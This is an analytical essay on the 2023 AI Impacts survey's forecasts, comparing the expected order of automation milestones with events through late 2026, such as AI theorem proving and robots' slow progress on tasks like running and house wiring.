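The survey describes the tasks precisely, which makes them easier to compare with events. Unlike the LEGO task, the laundry task allows specialized hardware. So if Daniel Susskind is right that some robots already fold laundry more productively than people, machines may have reached the laundry milestone, even if no household robot could tidy a bedroom.

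The running task is a 5-kilometer race against the fastest people. In April 2025 the winning robot in a half marathon for humanoids in Beijing took about two hours and forty minutes, with people running alongside and changing its batteries. At that pace, 5 kilometers would take about 38 minutes, while the fastest people need less than 13. One early race is a poor guide to how quickly robots improve, and running speed has little to do with most hands-on jobs.

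House wiring is the most informative of the physical tasks. Construction robots have mostly done much smaller parts of the work. The toolmaker Hilti, for example, sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings according to a digital building plan. An operator has to drive it into position, and tradespeople then do the installation. To wire a house, a robot would also have to route cable through the frame, connect it to sockets and switches, and test the result.

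### How long is the actual lag?

By late 2026 AI had solved a famous open problem and had met or nearly met the survey's standard for publishable theorems and machine-learning papers. Unless robots made a sudden leap in 2026, machines will be able to wire a house only after they can do tasks that respondents expected to take longer.

So there is probably an actual lag between the hardest mental tasks on the list and the hardest physical one, but its length is not yet known. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was only three months old in December 2026. Events so far are compatible with robots first being able to wire houses in 2029, which would make the lag about three years, or in 2095, which would make it about as long as the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

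One reason to expect the shorter delay is that much of the work of building a better robot is mental, and AI can now do a good deal of it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that engineers were using its models for computer-aided design, circuit boards and simulation. However, proofs are unusually easy for machines to practice on, because a computer can check each attempt in Lean with very little computation. Checking whether a robot has wired a socket properly requires a physical socket. Success in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how soon robots will catch up, or to how soon AI will master mental work that a computer can't check.

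### What the lag shows about the 2023 answers

The surveyed researchers forecast that AI would be able to wire a house before it could prove the theorems. In late 2026, AI proves theorems and robots struggle with cables. If physical work is lagging behind mathematics, events have contradicted those forecasts, and the researchers can't have based their late date for FAOL on a pattern they didn't expect.

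A forecast can come true for reasons the forecaster didn't have in mind. If someone predicts that snow will make a train late, and it is late because the driver overslept, the delay doesn't show that the person knew anything about the driver. Likewise, FAOL could turn out to be late because of robots even if respondents gave it a late date because they were thinking of mathematicians and chief executives.

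A minority of the FAOL group may still have expected robots to lag by decades. The actual lag would make them look perceptive, but it wouldn't be evidence that more of the group agreed with them.

Events also don't yet show that the late FAOL date is right. Someone who expected full automation in 2050 would also expect robots to be unable to wire a house in 2026. If anything, the mathematical results count against the respondents who gave late dates because they expected the work of mathematicians or scientists not to be automated until the next century.

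The events of autumn 2026 create a useful test because they were much bigger news about mental work than about physical work. If AI Impacts repeats its questions, respondents who expected mathematicians or AI researchers to be automated last now have a strong reason to give earlier FAOL dates. Those who expected plumbers to be last have less reason to, although they might expect AI to speed up robotics too. A much earlier FAOL date would suggest that doubts about mental work had kept the forecast late, while a slightly earlier one would favor the physical explanation.

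The write-in answers would help separate these possibilities. In 2023 the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics. If many respondents now name electricians and plumbers instead, the most likely reason is that they have learned something about robots and software since 2023. That would mean they weren't relying on this knowledge when they gave the forecasts that produced the 69-year gap. If the FAOL date stays near 2116 after such a switch, physical work will have become a reason for the gap, which it mostly wasn't in 2023.
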